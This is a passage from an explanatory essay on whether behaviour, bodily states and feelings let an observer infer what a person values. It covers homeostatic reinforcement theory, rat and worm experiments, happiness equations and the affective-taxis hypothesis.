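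This inference depends on the theory. Without it, a drink when very thirsty and a drink when slightly thirsty are two different outcomes, and we can't infer what the hiker thinks of one from what he thinks of the other. The observer also has to know how thirsty he is and what he expects to find along the path. If he knows there is a spring around the corner, he may take the sandwich even when he is very thirsty. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) similarly argues that to explain what animals do, we need a model of their internal state, the resources around them and what they have learned to predict.

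Some ambiguities would remain even if we observed someone at every level of thirst. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward, representing pleasure unrelated to need. They show that, with the squared drive, adding T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, or as misjudging the body's state by that amount. If the hiker's bottle turned out to be worth 16 to him when he was 4 units short and 8 when he was 2 units short, we couldn't tell whether he took extra pleasure in the drink, had a higher set point, or misjudged his body's state.

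| Explanation | Bottle when short of 4 units | Bottle when short of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| He enjoys the taste (T = 4) | 12 + 4 = 16 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| His set point is 1 unit higher than we thought | 25 − 9 = 16 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| He feels 1 unit thirstier than he is | 25 − 9 = 16 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

Someone looking after him would want to know which explanation was true, because he needs the extra water if his set point is higher, but drinking it is a mistake if he is misjudging his thirst. Offering bottles of different sizes could separate the first explanation from the others, provided that his enjoyment of the taste did not grow with the amount. Neither this test nor a blood test would separate the second from the third, because both imply the same amount of water in his body and differ in how much he ought to have. The theory describes his body in detail but does not determine whether he is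 making an error.

An experiment published in 1969 suggests that the brain guesses what a drink will do from its taste, whereas the formula assumes that the brain knows. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. When that key stopped working, a new yellow key delivered water to the mouths of some animals and directly to the stomachs of others. Only the animals that could taste the water started pecking the yellow key. Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace K in the reward formula with the brain's estimate of K. They suggest that animals like saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate how much good it will do. If they are right, wants and beliefs can be confused even in the sense of taste. Someone who drinks a diet cola may like sweetness itself, or may be acting on an unconscious and false estimate of the drink's calories.

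The theory excludes the reversed explanation, in which the hiker wants to be as thirsty as possible and always picks the worse option, because it defines reward as a fall in distance from the set point. There is a good independent reason for that definition, since animals that wanted to leave their set points would have died out. This is better support than most signal models have, but it covers only the needs that keep a body alive. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves, and that their theory does not yet apply to rewards with no known set point, such as company or novelty.

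### A cue that changed from repulsive to attractive

An experiment with rats shows how badly an observer can go wrong by ignoring the body. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats that when one metal lever appeared, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would enter their mouths through a tube. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever that predicted sugar.

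After at least 50 pairings of levers and tastes, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state they had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. Although the rats had only ever known the taste as disgusting, they went to the lever the first time they saw it in this new state, then sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore a third lever that predicted nothing. Days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

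An observer who had watched all the training and attached a fixed reward to each lever would have been certain that the rats disliked the salt lever. The homeostatic formula gives the right answer, because 2 units of salt are worth 0 − 4 = −4 to a rat at its set point and 9 − 1 = 8 to a rat that is 3 units short. However, this works only if the rat remembers that the lever means salt and recalculates the value from its present state. In the simplest version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal has to learn by experience what each act is worth in each state, so it could not know what to do in a new state.

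Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a different formula, in which the brain's current state adds to or subtracts from the value the rat has learned. Both accounts fit the result, but theirs leaves an observer with more possible interpretations unless something independent of the rat's behaviour determines how much a given salt shortage should add.

In earlier experiments, rats with the same new appetite did *not* perform actions that had previously brought them salt until they had tasted it again. Whether a rat seems to want salt can therefore depend on whether we watch it approach a cue or choose an action. Salt may also be an extreme case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that the taste of salt made rats' dopamine neurons less active than usual under normal conditions, but highly active when the rats were short of sodium. It suggests that no other food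 changes from a punishment to a reward in this way. More often, need changes how pleasant something is without switching it between pleasant and unpleasant. Food tastes better when we are hungry and warmth feels better when we are cold, an effect that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls *alliesthesia*.

### Bodies that anticipate and brains that guess

Besides responding to current needs through homeostasis, bodies prepare for needs that have not yet arisen. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and each injection followed a distinctive signal. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Someone who saw only the ninth day might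 have mistakenly concluded that the rats wanted to be hot.

This is an example of *allostasis*, which researchers explain in two ways. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the set point stays fixed and the animal learns that warming up early will keep it closer to that point overall. In the other account, the expected need moves the set point. Keramati and Gutkin say that this second account treats anticipation as always a reflex, while their own model implies that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold. This matters for learning values because a reflex is much weaker evidence of what an animal wants than a learned action.

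Moving set points make the theory more realistic but also less informative. If the hiker drinks before a climb when he is not short of water, we can say that his set point has risen, but we could say the same about anything else he drank. To constrain what an observer can infer, the theory would have to state in advance what moves the set point and how far. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that set points which adapt to experience might explain drug tolerance and obesity. If so, an observer would also have to decide whether to respect an addict's new set point or treat it as part of the illness.

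*Interoceptive inference* is the idea that the brain can't observe the body's state directly and has to infer it by combining signals from inside the body with its expectations. This helps explain how people could misjudge their own thirst, but it also creates new ambiguities. Suppose the hiker always expects to be short of 4 units of water in the afternoon and gives this expectation the same weight as his bodily signals. When he is short of 2, he will feel short of 3, and the bottle will seem worth 9 − 1 = 8. When he is short of 4, it will seem worth 12. These are the values in the earlier table for a hiker whose choice is half need and half liking, and with this size of bottle the two explanations give the same values at every level of thirst. To separate them, we would have to change what he expects. If we told him how much water he had actually lost and he switched to the sandwich, his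 expectation was probably the reason he had preferred the bottle.

A more radical version of this idea treats wanting and expecting as the same thing. According to the free energy theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms act to avoid states that would be surprising for a creature of their kind. Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive is equivalent to this surprise:

D(H) = −ln p(H)

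where p(H) is how probable the state is for such a creature. If so, an observer could estimate the drive simply by counting. If healthy people were ten times as likely to have a normal temperature as to have one that was a degree too high, the drive would be greater by ln 10, or about 2.3, at the higher temperature. But the observer has to count the right population. A man with chronic pain is in pain most of the time, so his own history would suggest that this was his preferred state. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this result by taking p from the states that evolution has led a species to occupy. That tells us about the needs people share, but not about what one person values differently from others.

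Lisa Feldman Barrett's *theory of constructed emotion* holds that the brain makes sense of what is happening in the body by using concepts learned from language, culture and past experience. A tight stomach can become fear, excitement or indigestion, depending on which concept the brain applies. The theory fits the evidence that no emotion has a bodily pattern of its own. It implies that an observer also needs to find out which concepts a person has and when they use them.

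It also offers much less of an inductive bias. The homeostatic formula has a few numbers that are roughly the same for everybody, whereas people have many emotional concepts, which differ between cultures and can change over a lifetime. Even a perfect model of the body would not reveal which concept a person was applying to a racing heart. Valence and arousal may be easier to model than particular emotions, since Barrett regards them as more basic. This may be why Sennesh and Ramstead concentrate on valence and look for its origins in the way simple animals steer. But they too say that the brain constructs the space in which people's feelings move, so their model would also have to explain how people learn to construct it.

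### An equation for happiness

Some computer models of emotion treat joy as a fall in drive, as *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) reports. Robb Rutledge and colleagues proposed a more widely tested link between feeling and reward in 2014. They asked people to play a series of gambles and report now and then how happy they were. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives their equation, which in slightly different notation is

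Happiness(t) = a₀ + a₁ Σ ρ^(t−j) CRⱼ + a₂ Σ ρ^(t−j) EVⱼ + a₃ Σ ρ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

The sums run over every round j up to the present round, t. CR is a certain (guaranteed) reward that the person chose instead of gambling. EV is the average value of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error, here the gamble's result minus EV. ρ, which is between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less. The baseline a₀ is the person's usual mood, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ set how strongly each kind of event affects mood.

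*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* tested a version of the equation that also allows mood to drift over time. On average, it explained 64 to 69 percent of the variation in people's ratings in three datasets and 47 percent in one from a clinic. Prediction errors affected mood more than expectations did.

Researchers normally use the equation to predict happiness from known rewards and odds. An observer of values would want to run it backwards. Suppose someone plays a gamble for a prize worth r to them, believes their chance of winning is q, and gets nothing if they lose. Leaving out the baseline and earlier rounds, their happiness is

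after a win: a₂qr + a₃(r − qr)
after a loss: a₂qr − a₃qr

The difference between the mood changes after a win and after a loss is a₃r, which does not depend on what the person believed. If a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 2, and a win raises their mood by 15 while a loss lowers it by 5, then the prize is worth 20/2 = 10 to them. We can then work out from the loss that q is one half. Measuring mood after both outcomes therefore lets us separate how much the person values the prize from what they believed, which we could not do from choices alone.

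This depends on knowing a₂ and a₃. If the person's mood did not respond to expectations, so that a₂ was 0, the same two readings would mean they had put their chance at one in four. If a₂ and a₃ were equal, expectations would cancel out and we could learn nothing about q. Researchers estimate these weights by assuming that people value the prizes in proportion to the money and believe the odds they have seen. Using the weights elsewhere would require assuming that a person's mood responds to a diagnosis or a divorce as it does to small sums of money.

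Inferring values from mood also requires observing both a win and a loss, but the woman at risk of Huntington disease can learn her result only once. Her mood before and after learning it would give two equations with three unknowns: how bad a bad result would be, how good a good one would be, and how likely she thought each was.

Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, did run a model of this kind backwards, for a simpler question. In each round, 33 people chose between two boxes, one of which usually contained more points than the other, and then steered a cursor past four barriers. Only the points affected their pay. Every two or three rounds they rated their happiness, and Chew and colleagues fitted the equation

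Happiness(t) = a Σ ρ^(t−j) Pointsⱼ + b Σ ρ^(t−j) Skillⱼ

where Skill is 1 for a round without collisions and 0 otherwise, before rescaling. On average, a was 0.39 and b was 0.18, so a typical difference in points affected happiness about twice as much as a typical difference in skill. But people varied widely, and some cared more about steering well than about the points. The people whose happiness depended more on skill also showed a relatively stronger response to it in a part of the brain that responds to many kinds of reward, with a correlation of 0.50.

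The participants' moods showed how much they enjoyed steering well. Their choices between boxes could not have shown this, because none of those choices depended on it. This is one of the better examples of a feeling revealing something that behaviour does not.

The result is still a long way from a reward function. The model can only weigh events that the researchers thought to include, and it explained about a quarter of the variation in happiness. Chew and colleagues also put everyone's ratings on a standard scale, which removes each person's baseline and overall strength of feeling. This prevents people who use more of the scale from dominating the results, but someone who cares deeply about both money and skill can end up with the same weights as someone who hardly cares about either.

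A model that includes the wrong events can also be misleading. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, people's happiness followed how surprising it was that they had won more closely than how much they had won. In one condition, a model based on surprise explained 50 percent of the variation in happiness, while a model based on the amount won explained 38 percent. An observer who inferred the value of a prize from the winner's mood might therefore have concluded that large and small prizes were worth about the same. Other people's outcomes can also affect mood. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* adds inequality between players to the equation, and *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* compares five versions, including one with the partner's prediction errors. If someone felt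 bad because their gamble had cost a partner money, an observer using the original equation would attribute the feeling to that person's own winnings.

### Looking for the brain's own reward functions

Several researchers have proposed that machines start from the rewards that evolution built into the brain. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human thought, and thousands of years of culture. They suggest that a machine should begin with the mammalian part as a rough first guess and refine it by observing people. In one of their examples, a household robot recognises that the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. The robot would be less likely to cook the pet if it began by assuming that mammals form attachments.

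They base this first guess on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The list would help a learner know what kinds of things people might value, but it does not include the numbers that a reward function needs. For example, a parent who works late might be neglecting care for the sake of seeking, or might be providing for the children, and a learner could not determine which from the list alone.

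Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, wants to work out the algorithms behind people's innate drives. He thinks evolutionarily old regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem compute drives and emotional reactions by fairly fixed rules, while the cortex learns about the world and plans. Fixed rules can easily penalise pain, but it is much harder to see how they could reward fairness, because each person's cortex learns that concept for itself and the genes cannot specify in advance where it will be stored. Byrnes has suggested that innate circuits might respond to the feelings people have when they imagine or empathise with someone else. If he is right, the built-in part of the reward function may be fairly small, but an observer would also need to know what a person had learned in order to infer their values.

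*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, considers three ways to find the brain's goals. The first is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's internal activity most resembles the brain's. The second is to infer the brain's reward functions from what neuroscientists know about its reward systems. The third is to catalogue ancient drives and build simulated agents that have them. A difficulty with the first method is that networks with different objectives might match brain recordings equally well.

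The roadmap proposes copying some human motives and discarding others, such as aggression and the desire for power. This is sensible, but no map of the brain could show which motives to discard, so the choice is a normative assumption.

By 2026, this research has mostly produced models of particular needs and moods. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to how dopamine responds to salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to how the brain might adjust learned values to the state of the body. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learn to move around to meet their needs, without any reward for movement itself. They treat the extension to human motives beyond physical needs as an open problem.

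Keramati and Gutkin explain how value can spread beyond food and water. Money becomes valuable because it predicts things that reduce drives, just as a light that comes before food becomes valuable to an animal. To explain a person's values this way, an observer would have to reconstruct the associations that person had learned over their whole life. The woman who is putting off her test has no known set point for hope or for knowledge of her genes. A theory of the body could help with her case only if it explained why it came to matter so much to her that she might carry a particular gene, an idea she learned as an adult.

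## The affective-taxis hypothesis, step by step

A bacterium finds food by sensing whether the concentration of a nutrient rises or falls as it swims. When the concentration rises, the bacterium swims for longer before it tumbles and heads in a random new direction. On average, this takes it towards the food. Biologists call this kind of steering *taxis*. Taxis follows a *gradient*, which is how steeply and in what direction something such as temperature or the concentration of a chemical changes from place to place.

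Sennesh and Ramstead think that human feeling grew out of taxis. They suggest that the first brains to steer this way belonged to early bilaterians, the ancestors people share with worms and insects. The earliest form of valence may have linked the state of an animal's body to its movement, so that a hungry animal headed for food. In the ancestors of vertebrates, a sheet of nerve tissue later folded into a tube inside the body. Building on work by the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, Sennesh and Ramstead propose that the steering system then began to guide the animal through states of its own body as well as through space. The ability to predict rewards came later still and changed how fast the animal moved.

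On this view, valence is the rate at which things improve along the path someone is taking. A woman who comes in from the snow and sits by a fire would feel pleasure while she warmed up, and the pleasure would fade once she was warm.

Sennesh and Ramstead also draw on Amitai Shenhav's *affective gradient hypothesis* (2024), the idea that all motivated behaviour follows the slopes of a landscape of good and bad feelings. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) describes its data on people working for money as consistent with theories of this kind. This is weak support, because the data are also consistent with people simply wanting the money.

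The evolutionary story matters for learning values because features that survived in many species probably work in similar ways in all of them. If valence is one of these features, researchers could study it in a simple animal and use what they learn as an inductive bias when studying people. Sennesh and Ramstead say that anatomists could check the story, but they don't report that anyone has.

### Valence as a slope

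Let z be an animal's position, v its velocity and γ(z) the density of whatever attracts it at that position. The height of the landscape is log γ. Sennesh and Ramstead propose that the animal's senses report how fast this height is changing:

r(t) = d/dt log γ(z(t)) = ∇log γ(z) · v

The second step applies the chain rule. The gradient ∇log γ points straight uphill, and its length is the steepness of the slope. The signal is therefore the steepness times the animal's speed times the cosine of the angle between its path and the uphill direction. It is largest when the animal heads straight uphill, zero when it moves across the slope without climbing or descending, and negative when it goes downhill.

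Because of the logarithm, only proportional changes count. Going from 10 units of nutrient to 20 adds log 2, or about 0.69, and so does going from 100 to 200. Biologists call this *fold-change detection*. Sennesh and Ramstead think some of a worm's sensory neurons work this way. They acknowledge that direct evidence is limited, and say finding the same property in neurons that sense the inside of the body would support their hypothesis.

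Suppose an animal lives on a line and the best place is at 3, with log γ = −(z − 3)²/2. The slope at position z is then 3 − z.

| Position | Height of landscape | Slope | Signal when moving right at speed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Positions 1 and 5 are equally good, but the animal feels good at 1 because it is approaching the best place, and bad at 5 because it is leaving it. The trip from 1 to 3 takes 4 units of time, during which the signal falls steadily from 1 to 0. Its average is 0.5, so it adds up to 2, which is the difference in height between the two positions. If every position were 100 units higher, the signal would be exactly the same. A complete record of the signal would therefore show how much better one place is than another, but not whether either is good.

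This calculation assumes that the landscape does not change. Sennesh and Ramstead let it depend on the animal's needs, β, so the height can change even if the animal does not move. For example, if log γ = −β(z − 3)²/2 and β doubles from 1 to 2 while the animal waits at position 1, the height falls from −2 to −4. The total rate of change, d/dt log γ, includes this fall, but the slope formula, ∇log γ · v, gives zero because the animal is not moving. Sennesh and Ramstead treat the two as equal, which is true only while needs are constant. Growing hungrier could count as movement if z described the state of the body, but someone would have to specify which changes belong to z and which to β.

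Real animals also move partly at random. Sennesh and Ramstead describe this with *Langevin dynamics*, an equation from physics for a particle that drifts in one direction while random jolts push it around:

dz = ∇log γ(z) dt + √2 dW

The random part is dW. At position 1, the animal drifts 0.02 uphill in 0.01 units of time, while a typical jolt moves it about 0.14 in either direction. The jolts largely cancel out over time, but the drift keeps pulling the animal back towards the peak. In the long run, the time it spends around each position is proportional to γ, so in the example it spends about 68 percent of its time between 2 and 4. Statisticians use the same equation to draw samples from probability distributions, so Sennesh and Ramstead can describe taxis as a form of Bayesian inference.

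### Does feeling follow change or level?

Others had already proposed that valence is a rate of change. In *active inference*, the part of Friston's free energy theory that deals with action, free energy is roughly a measure of how badly an organism's sensations fit its predictions. Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli suggested in 2013 that people feel good when free energy is falling. In 2021, a team that included Ramstead linked valence instead to the difference between the prediction errors an organism expects and those it gets. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) lists several other versions and adds one that gives more weight to events that matter to a person's idea of who they are. These versions could assign different valences to the same event, so an observer would have to choose a version before using feelings as evidence.

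All theories of pure change have difficulty explaining why steady misery hurts. If a man's back has been equally painful all week, he is not moving on the landscape, and the formula gives him a valence of zero. Supposing that his pain keeps fluctuating doesn't solve the problem, because the formula would then give him as many good moments as bad ones.

*Sense-Making phase transition framework for Affect* also describes feelings as a landscape, but the position of a low point gives the valence and its depth gives the arousal. A person could therefore settle at an unpleasant position and go on feeling bad. The difference matters to an observer because contentment means that things are good if feelings follow level, but a contented person may only be improving from a terrible state if feelings follow change.

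*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) keeps the rate and the logarithm but replaces the landscape. It proposes that an organism feels good when signals inside its body move it away from death and bad when they move it closer. Distance from death is measured by the logarithm of how strongly the organism's actions respond to changes in its internal settings. This logarithm falls to minus infinity when nothing responds any more, which gives the scale a reference point that no modeller has to choose.

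It also explains why feelings can be wrong about the body. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, so a stroke can destroy part of it painlessly, while someone who has lost an arm may still feel pain in the missing limb. In Balduzzi's simulation, when the signal from the body's energy reserve was blocked, the body failed to register that the reserve was running out. Stimulating the signal made it hungry when the reserve was full. But Balduzzi accepts that an organism in a steady state has a valence close to zero, whatever that state is, so the man with the bad back is a problem for this theory too.

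### Why start with a worm?

A slope is hard to observe directly in people because their behaviour also depends on what they have learned to expect. Sennesh and Ramstead see two ways round this, which are to switch off everything an animal has learned, or to study an animal that steers by taxis but does not learn to predict rewards over time. They take the second option and choose the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* because biologists have mapped its 302 neurons and their connections.

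Sennesh and Ramstead outline a decision problem in which the worm observes only part of the state of the world. The state consists of the worm's position and direction, the location and density of the attractants, and how much the worm needs each one. The worm can change its speed or turn. It observes the slope where it is, perhaps with some noise, and its reward is the signal r. The outline doesn't make clear whether this slope is the whole gradient or only the change along the worm's current path. A worm that observed the whole gradient could head straight uphill, but the sensory neurons that Sennesh and Ramstead describe would detect only the change along its path, so it would have to try different directions.

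Sennesh and Ramstead leave a full model of arousal for later work, but suggest roles for the chemical messengers dopamine and serotonin. They think dopamine controls how strongly a worm responds to feedback from its own movements, which helps it exploit nearby food. When experimenters activate the worm's dopamine neurons, it slows sharply, as if it had found a good patch of food. In vertebrates, dopamine usually makes movement more vigorous, so an observer could not use the same rule to interpret speed in worms and vertebrates.

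The evidence on serotonin is mixed. Activating serotonin neurons makes worms change their gait as if leaving a patch of food. But neurons in a worm's throat also release serotonin when they sense food, and the worm then slows down, feeds and eventually lays eggs. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that serotonin marks a shift from gathering resources to using them, and that it flattens the landscape so the worm stays put.

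### Can worms connect events across time?

Sennesh and Ramstead state that *C. elegans* can learn to associate cues from different senses but "does not associate them over time". If so, its movements depend only on what it senses now, and an observer need not work out what it expects. The standard test for association over time is *trace conditioning*, in which one stimulus ends before the other begins, so the animal must retain some trace of the first.

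Some evidence supports them. *Insulin Signaling and Dietary Restriction Differentially Influence the Decline of Learning and Memory with Age* (2010) found that worms learned to like the smell of butanone only if it was present together with food. Bhatla (2014), in *Tasting light through hydrogen peroxide*, tried to teach worms to connect smells with events such as a flash of light or a puff of carbon dioxide, but could not show trace conditioning, in which the smell ends before the event begins.

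Other experiments suggest the opposite. In 2011, Hisayuki Amano and Ichiro Maruyama dipped worms briefly in propanol, which normally attracts worms, and 30 seconds later in acid. After several rounds, the worms were less attracted to propanol. Bhatla was doubtful because the result was the same when the acid came first, and because traces of either chemical might have stayed on the worms. Pribadi and Chalasani (2022), in *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, report that the worms learned less when the gap between dips was longer. This could be either because their memory of the first chemical was fading or because more of the chemical had washed off.

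A later experiment from the laboratory where Bhatla worked is harder to explain away. In *C. elegans Can Learn To Associate a Temporally Precise Delivery of Paired Stimuli*, Lee and Horvitz (2021) paired a smell with unpleasant light, which leaves no residue. The worms learned to back away from the smell even when there was a gap between the two stimuli, and the order mattered. The conference abstract does not give the size of the effect. Mutants with defective dopamine signalling learned less well than normal worms, and those with defective serotonin signalling learned faster, so these chemicals affect learning as well as movement.

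The claim that worms do not associate cues over time therefore looks wrong. Sennesh and Ramstead also write of a "relative absence" of such learning, which is easier to defend. They list this learning among abilities that may have evolved in vertebrates, but *Trace conditioning in insects* (2013) reviews evidence of it in insects, so it is either older than vertebrates or evolved more than once.

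Even if worms could not learn across a gap, they would still have something like expectations. According to Bhatla, worms seek out the temperature at which they have been fed and avoid one at which they have starved, probably because they expect to find food at the first and not at the second. *Appetitive Olfactory Learning and Long-Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2017) notes that some studies failed to find a lasting association of this kind, but experiments with other cues give similar results:

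- Rahmani, McMillen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying regulators of associative learning using a protein-labelling approach in Caenorhabditis elegans*, gave worms food without salt, and the worms came to prefer lower concentrations of salt.
- In a T-shaped maze, worms that had found food in one arm on five trials were more likely to choose that arm later, when there was no food to sense. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2025) reports that mutants lacking dopamine did so less often.
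- *Resolving transitions between distinct phases of memory consolidation at high resolution* (2024) found that a cue whose meaning worms had learned could itself be used to train them.

Bacteria that make worms ill and eventually kill them are the most troubling case for an observer. Bhatla explains that worms are attracted to these bacteria at first and need at least four hours of exposure to learn to avoid their smell. An observer who took the worm's movements as a record of its landscape would conclude that the deadly bacteria were good for it at first and became bad for it hours later. It seems more natural to say that the worm made a mistake and then learned better, but its movements alone do not show that. Wants and beliefs are therefore hard to tell apart even in the worm, which was supposed to be simple enough to avoid this problem.

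### What the landscape would reveal

Suppose, even so, that an animal really does follow the slope of a landscape, apart from noise. Karin and Alon (2022), in *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system*, use a more general version of the Langevin equation to describe how vertebrates seek rewards:

dx = χ∇log R(x) dt + √(2D) dW

R(x) is the reward the animal expects at position x, χ is how strongly it responds to the slope and D is the amount of noise. Let P(x) be the share of time it spends near x. In the long run, the drift uphill must balance the random spread away from crowded places. In one dimension, this means that χP(log R)′ = DP′, where the dash marks the slope. Dividing by DP gives (log P)′ = (χ/D)(log R)′, so

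P(x) ∝ R(x)^β, where β = χ/D

(This β is an exponent and is unrelated to needs.) If β is 1 and one feeder offers four times as much reward as another, an animal will spend four times as long at the better one. Many species come close to this, a pattern psychologists call the *matching law*. Karin and Alon estimate that β is above 10 for the bacterium *E. coli*, so it would spend over a million times as long at the better feeder.

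An observer who knows only how an animal divides its time can't separate R from β. If the animal spends four times as long at one feeder as at another, the first feeder may be worth four times as much with β = 1, or twice as much with β = 2. As with softmax choice, a steep landscape with a lot of noise can produce the same behaviour as a shallow one with little noise.

An observer who knew the animal's exact path could determine D from its small random movements, but would still know only the product of χ and the slope. The observer couldn't tell whether an animal that hurried uphill had a steep landscape or responded strongly to a gentle one. Sennesh and Ramstead's equation removes this ambiguity by assuming that χ and D are both 1. Their suggestion about serotonin would bring the ambiguity back, because if serotonin flattened a worm's landscape by half, the worm would move just like one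 whose needs were half as strong.

Brain measurements might supply the missing number. In Karin and Alon's model, β is the gain of the dopamine neurons divided by their normal firing rate. They estimated both at about 5 spikes per second in mice, which gives β ≈ 1 and agrees with the matching law. But to estimate the gain, they assumed that reward rises linearly with the amount of water a mouse receives. If reward rose with the square of the amount instead, the gain and β would each be half as large, and the predicted behaviour would be the same. Gambles could settle this, because when a cue signals a 50 percent chance of a reward and the reward arrives, the expected reward doubles whatever its size. But an observer would have to know that the animal believed the odds.

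Such gambles also show that fold-change detection can hide the size of a reward. Philippe Tobler and colleagues gave monkeys cues that signalled a 50% chance of receiving 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 millilitres of liquid. When the liquid came, dopamine neurons responded equally to all three amounts. Karin and Alon explain that expected reward had doubled each time. The neurons did respond more strongly to the cues for larger amounts, so their activity still carried some information about size. However, the model predicts that making every reward in an animal's life ten times as large would change neither the signal nor the behaviour. We therefore could not use the signal to determine which of two people had more at stake.

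Sennesh and Ramstead propose training a neural network on an animal's movements to infer a landscape, treating each movement as evidence of which way is uphill. This method rules out the reversed explanation and Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, but only by making the normative assumption that animals move uphill. Under that assumption, the worm that approaches deadly bacteria is either showing what it values or moving at random.

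Reading the valence signal itself would be more useful, because an observer would not have to assume that the animal moves in the right direction. If the animal walked right from position 5 and the signal was −1, the observer could conclude that it was making things worse for itself. The observer would still have to know the signal's scale and whether higher values mean better or worse, and no one has found a signal in people for which we know both.

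Changing needs also make the landscape harder to infer. Once an animal has eaten, it may leave the food to look for warmth, so an observer who combined a whole day's movements would infer a landscape that the animal never followed. To avoid this, the observer would need to measure the animal's needs separately, as in the example of the thirsty hiker.

In people, the main obstacle is learning. Sennesh and Ramstead themselves say that a vertebrate's behaviour at any moment reflects the landscape it predicts over the long run. In Karin and Alon's model, too, the animal has to learn where rewards are. When the woman at risk of Huntington disease turns away from the clinic, she is following a downward slope. The steepness of that slope, like her racing heart, could reflect either dread or pessimism.

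### How far the proposal has got

Sennesh and Ramstead do not prove that their hypothesis makes anyone's values identifiable, and they report no experiment in which they infer the values of a person or a worm. They acknowledge that methods for inferring rewards from taxis would have the same identifiability problems as IRL.

Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that the worm is far from a human being. A model of people would need many more dimensions than hunger and temperature, as well as learning over time, the concepts people use to make sense of their feelings, and their ideas about what others think. Sennesh and Ramstead plan to add these abilities in roughly the order in which they evolved. But these abilities also make people's values hard to infer, so the worm model leaves out most of the problem. They nevertheless claim that energy functions based on the body's needs can capture things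 like the desire to keep a promise. They give no example of such a function, and it is hard to see what bodily state a promise would correspond to.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the proposed worm model or a direct test of the hypothesis. Balduzzi's survey of theories that treat valence as a rate does not mention the hypothesis. Some of the tools already exist. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) applied IRL to worms moving across temperature gradients. A reasonable first test would be to infer a landscape from the movements and neural signals of well-fed worms, then predict where the same worms would go when hungry. To beat ordinary IRL, the model would have to predict better than one fitted to the movements alone.

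## Whether feelings reveal values

If the affective-taxis hypothesis, or some better theory, succeeded completely, a machine could measure exactly how pleasant or unpleasant every thought and event was to a person, and identify what each feeling was about. It might find that the woman at risk of Huntington disease feels terrible whenever she imagines a bad result. Even then, these measurements might not reveal what she values.

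People who believe that feelings and values are closely linked make at least three different claims. The first is that feelings *are* values, so a bad result is bad for a person simply because it feels bad. The second is that feelings are *evidence* of values, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. The third and most modest is that feelings are one *cause* of values, along with upbringing, habit and argument. Suppose a pill could permanently remove a person's dread of a bad result and change nothing else.

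| If feelings are | The pill would |
|---|---|
| Her values | Remove her reason for avoiding the test |
| Evidence of her values | Destroy some evidence and leave her values as they were |
| One cause of her values | Perhaps affect what she comes to value later, but not necessarily what she values now |

A machine built on the first claim might give her the pill whenever that was easier than helping her in some other way. If the second claim is right, the pill would remove a sign of the problem and leave the problem in place.

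### The case for a close link

In a game called Less Is More, children receive the treats on the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the two on the other tray, even though they understand the rule. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) uses this game to argue that a record of choices is a poor definition of what someone values, since the children presumably did not want fewer treats.

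The proposed replacement starts from the long-run value of a state instead of its immediate reward. Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group situations with similar prospects of reward, and that the brain marks these concepts with good or bad feelings. On this view, human values are the concepts marked in this way. Someone who has often been happy among friends comes to value friendship for its own sake, and may keep valuing it after the original source of reward is gone.

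Feelings spread in the way this theory predicts, which is some evidence for it. A person who is afraid of snakes may refuse to visit a zoo, and later become anxious whenever someone might suggest a visit. If seeing a snake has a value of −10 and each earlier step has nine-tenths of the value of the next, visiting the zoo has a value of −9 and being invited has a value of −8.1. Programs that learn from reward also pass values from later steps to earlier ones in this way.

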